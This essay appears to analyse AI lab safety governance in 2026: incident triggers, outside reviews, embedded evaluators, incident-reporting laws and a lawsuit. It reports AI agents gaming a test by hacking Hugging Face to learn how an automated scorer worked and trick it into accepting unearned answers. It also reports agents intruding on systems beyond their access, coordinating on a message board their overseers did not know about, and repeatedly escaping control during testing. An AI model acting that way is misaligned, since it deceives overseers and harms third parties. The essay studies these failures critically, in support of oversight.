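No decision gets a clear yes to all three questions. A missing trigger makes the next decision harder to predict, but a decision made without one can still be right. OpenAI was right to stop training after the attack, even though no rule required it to.

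The tighter rules mostly followed incidents that outsiders could learn about, while neither company produced a comparable finding to justify loosening its rules. This is a reason to ask for more evidence when a company relaxes a commitment. A company that pauses unnecessarily loses weeks of work and notices immediately, but if it removes a necessary protection, nobody may notice until someone is harmed.

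In *Developing AI Risk Management*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that companies should publish early commitments, try them out and revise them often, much as they do with products, because thorough research on AI risks could take decades to mature. Critics would do better to ask how often a company revises its framework, and whether it lists and eventually resolves the open questions, than to complain that the first version lacks rigour.

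Karnofsky is right that a company afraid of changing its commitments will promise very little. But frequent revision alone doesn't show that a company is responding to evidence, because a company that weakens a rule whenever it becomes expensive also revises often. His suggestion about open questions is better, because if OpenAI had recorded in 2025 what evidence would bring persuasion back into its framework, later readers could check whether that evidence had appeared.

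### Learning from failures

A company with well-chosen triggers still can't decide for everyone else during an incident. Mengesha argues that frontier safety frameworks focus on preventing shocks and neglect the capacity to respond to and learn from them. He credits the frameworks with clear internal triggers, but these are sorted by type of danger and apply inside one company. They don't cover cases such as agents committing large-scale crime, or psychological harm that develops slowly among vulnerable users. In a crisis, companies, governments and infrastructure operators might be discussing their responses together for the first time.

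Mengesha attributes the neglect to incentives. A company that prepares for failure pays for the preparation, but everyone benefits. Leaders may also prefer vague triggers because precise ones limit their freedom when competition is intense. Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. He cites experiments based on climate change in which people who wanted to prevent a disaster together stopped contributing enough once they didn't know exactly where the danger point was.

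One proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of possible incidents, and AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do, when and with what resources. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. A company could put up a bond and lose it if it failed to act when the conditions set in its own plan were met.

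Filing plans in advance might have helped after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI took four days from the public announcement to realise that its own agents were responsible. If both companies had filed plans for an attack by an AI developer's agents, Hugging Face's might have included sending technical details to every large developer, and OpenAI's might have included checking its running evaluations against those details. That could have shortened the delay, although it wouldn't have prevented the breach.

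Mengesha recognises that companies might file impressive plans they can't or won't carry out, and that the authority might then feel safer than it should. The library could also miss the incident that actually happens. Developers can learn from failures on their own, as OpenAI did when it changed its monitoring, isolation and rules for restarting after July. But most of that learning took place inside one company, and its August measures didn't prevent the September incident.

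Shared triggers would also address the worry about rivals that led Anthropic to change its policy, since each company would know when its competitors were supposed to stop too. In September 2026 OpenAI called for compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Such an agreement could take years, but Mengesha's minimum version needs only a set of scenarios, some willing participants, regular exercises and a body to review the participants' plans. A few developers could therefore begin by using the July attack as a scenario and comparing what each would have done on the first day.

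## Who checks the developer's judgement?

Even if developers compared their plans for an incident like the July attack, each would still judge its own case. When no standard covers a failure, the company that built the model decides what counts as a failure, which test to use and when the fix is good enough. A long investigation costs the company money and delays its products, so it has a reason to decide that a short one is enough.

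On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has ruled on the claim, and the two counts may use different definitions of an incident. But if Bonta is right, nobody relying on OpenAI's publications could have known the larger figure.

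### Inside the company

OpenAI's leaders decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. The board's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can halt a release. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. They had to report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no shares in the company and helps choose its directors. In both companies, the executives who judge the safeguards also want the product to succeed.

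Outsiders can see some of the resulting decisions, such as the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, but very little of the argument behind them. They know more about cases in which the decision-makers lacked information. The leaders of OpenAI's July response didn't know about the agents' message board, so they couldn't have told a committee about it. The committee's power to halt releases also wouldn't have covered the unreleased model that led the attack.

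The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the biological-weapons classifiers Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not cover contractors' chats until April 2026. Roughly 400,000 chats a day went unprotected for eleven months. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself in its August 2026 risk report. A company could catch such a lapse within days by regularly sending a harmless test request through every route to the model and checking that the filter responds. This requires no new science, but it does need someone responsible for checking that approved protections are switched on.

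### Staff who left

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. He resigned at the start of October 2026 and explained why in an *Atlantic* essay, which Mowshowitz quotes at length. As far as Robinson knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft fly safely or keeping nuclear reactors from melting down. He wants AI companies to use that expertise. He also wants new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, and he wants it before the companies build much more capable systems.

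Robinson mainly criticises iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of looking for problems in systems and improving the protections in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are growing as systems become more capable.

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. But Joshua Achiam, who still works there, called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct" and said that practices suited to the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. People who resign in protest are a self-selected group, so agreement from someone who stayed is useful evidence.

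Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, regrets helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that it had been a massive success, and that if AI is now too dangerous to scale much further, the company will have learned this through iterative deployment. That is a fair defence of releasing a system to discover what nobody could have predicted, but it doesn't answer Brundage's narrower complaint that companies ship products with flaws they already know about, which gets the products out sooner without helping the companies learn faster.

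Outsiders can learn less from other departures. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, left in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he didn't specify why he was leaving. Some former staff have predicted human extinction, a prediction nobody can check in advance. Robinson's claim about expertise is much easier to check, since OpenAI could say how many safety engineers it has hired from aviation or nuclear power.

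OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, reportedly for mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny found no reported connection between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified. Even if they were, employees may now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions. OpenAI could reduce that hesitation by publishing what staff are allowed to say.

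### What reviewers could see

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse the Hugging Face attack, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. Forlini reports that they received about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the chain of thought, and spoke to staff. They found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they hadn't earned. Many reports had said that the agents were looking for the test's answers, but the agents could already produce those. A fix that locked the answers away more securely would have left the main motive in place.

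The review's dates excluded most of OpenAI's own mistakes, from its handling of the early warnings to its late discovery of the breach. The reviewers could therefore say a lot about what the agents did but much less about why people failed to stop them. For an explanation of those failures, readers depend mostly on OpenAI's report. The victim of an attack can study its own records without the developer's permission, and Hugging Face published a technical account on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's.

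METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says that OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the reviewers had no independent right to reveal what it had redacted. The arrangement probably helped OpenAI improve its system more than it helped outsiders judge it.

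METR's investigation of Anthropic's break-ins has broader terms than the Hugging Face review. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. METR can therefore look for early signs, which the Hugging Face review largely couldn't do because of the dates it covered. Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September. It lasts eight weeks and the two sides can extend it, but no findings seem to have appeared by early December.

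Other reviews concern the company's reasoning about risk. In its published risk reports, Anthropic argues how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several chapters. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses the chapter on automated research in the February 2026 report, drawing on material that included a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published the review in two versions, and the later one anticipates changes to Anthropic's public report, so the outside review seems to have led the company to revise its argument.

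The same chapter of the August report also led to a disagreement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both judgements can be right, because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. A developer that waits until it is sure a model has crossed the threshold loses some of the time the warning was supposed to provide.

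The UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test models under voluntary agreements with developers, and can draw on their governments' knowledge of real attacks. AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5 helped explain Anthropic's break-ins, but the test also affected real people and organisations, so outside testers need good containment as much as developers do.

METR took part in so many of these reviews that a blind spot in its methods could affect them all. It also needs continued access from companies it may have to criticise, though it has other sources of money. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. It also mentions two security incidents at METR in 2026. METR believes that no sensitive information was accessed, but the incidents lend some support to developers' worries about handing over their secrets.

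### The September pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Evaluators with this access could watch a model during training and follow decisions as the company makes them, instead of reconstructing them afterwards.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team this kind of access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI, based on Mowshowitz's account and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers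 to assess AI safety*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Material needed to assess four agreed claims about particular models and periods |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information it considers too sensitive for security or commercial reasons, or too difficult to provide |
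| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain the effect |

Anthropic has come close to keeping its promise with METR, but OpenAI hasn't yet kept its promise with Apollo. Apollo's team can interview only employees OpenAI has approved, and if anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has refused. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read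 the company's internal Slack messages.

These limits would matter in a case like the Hugging Face attack. The most useful witness might be a researcher who saw something odd in May, whom OpenAI might not think to put on the list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

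METR has more freedom at OpenAI than Apollo does. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access, and it will search the company's largest RL run to date for misaligned behaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Goodfire will study models' internals mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its work is useful but closer to consultancy than to inspection.

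Anthropic's other arrangements are weaker than its agreement with METR. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report, but needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has also appointed the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluations directly. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement, so Anthropic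 should explain how Accenture meets it.

Both companies chose their evaluators and could decline to renew the agreements. Under a stronger arrangement, someone else would choose the evaluator and a common fund would pay for the work, so that evaluators couldn't lose their next contract for writing a critical report.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, legally requires some disclosures that were previously voluntary. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of their assessments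 of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The act's definition of an incident leaves a lot to judgement. Most of it requires injury, death or catastrophic harm, and the attack on Hugging Face caused none of these. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents were in a test of hacking, which is not quite a test of deception, so lawyers could argue either way about whether that exception applies. The developer makes the first decision about whether to report. Bonta brought his case under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to all kinds of businesses.

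New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to large frontier developers. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred. That is shorter than California's usual limit, but a developer that takes weeks to make the determination can still report the incident weeks after it happened.

In the European Union, duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must report serious incidents without undue delay. The code of practice sets deadlines for this, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It also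 calls for independent outside evaluation of many models, with exceptions. The duties cover models on the EU market, so they fit less well with research models that a company keeps to itself.

Reporting deadlines help only after someone discovers an incident. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government about its agent's intrusion into a health portal, and a five-day limit would have eliminated most of that delay. It would not have shortened the nearly eight weeks before anyone noticed the intrusion.

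California's act doesn't require an outside audit, but it protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. This protection doesn't cover outside evaluators, which leaves a gap now that companies are inviting them in. None of these laws requires a developer to get approval for a fix before restarting a model.

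A lawsuit can go further. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The fines would matter less, since 80 violations at $2,500 for each of the two defendants would total $400,000, although a court could count violations differently. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Other companies' failures don't show that OpenAI took reasonable care, but they are a good reason for rules that apply to every company.

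### Rivals as reviewers

Other developers have the expertise to check a company's work, and they don't need its money. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety evaluations on each other's models and published the results, in what OpenAI called a first-of-its-kind exercise. Competitors might exaggerate the faults they find, but they have less reason to when they are testing each other's models. The exercise covered only models already public, so a similar one in 2026 would have missed the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

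Developers have more to lose by opening unreleased models to a rival than to an outside evaluator. They already worry that evaluators will take secrets to competitors, and METR and Redwood had to use OpenAI's devices, which stayed on its premises. But developers can describe a failure and the fixes they tried without revealing a model's architecture. For most newly observed failures, other companies would need little more than that to start looking for the same problem.

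Liability may be the bigger obstacle. Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's own published reports of misbehaviour, and lawyers at other companies will have noticed. If a company's reports can be used as evidence against it, its safest course may be to investigate less and write less down. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of lacking transparency, so not publishing carries a legal risk too.

Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation mistakes and hazards from American pilots and others. The Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but accidents and crimes don't qualify. AI regulators could similarly reduce penalties for failures that a company reports promptly and increase them for failures it hides. The company would still have to compensate anyone it harmed.
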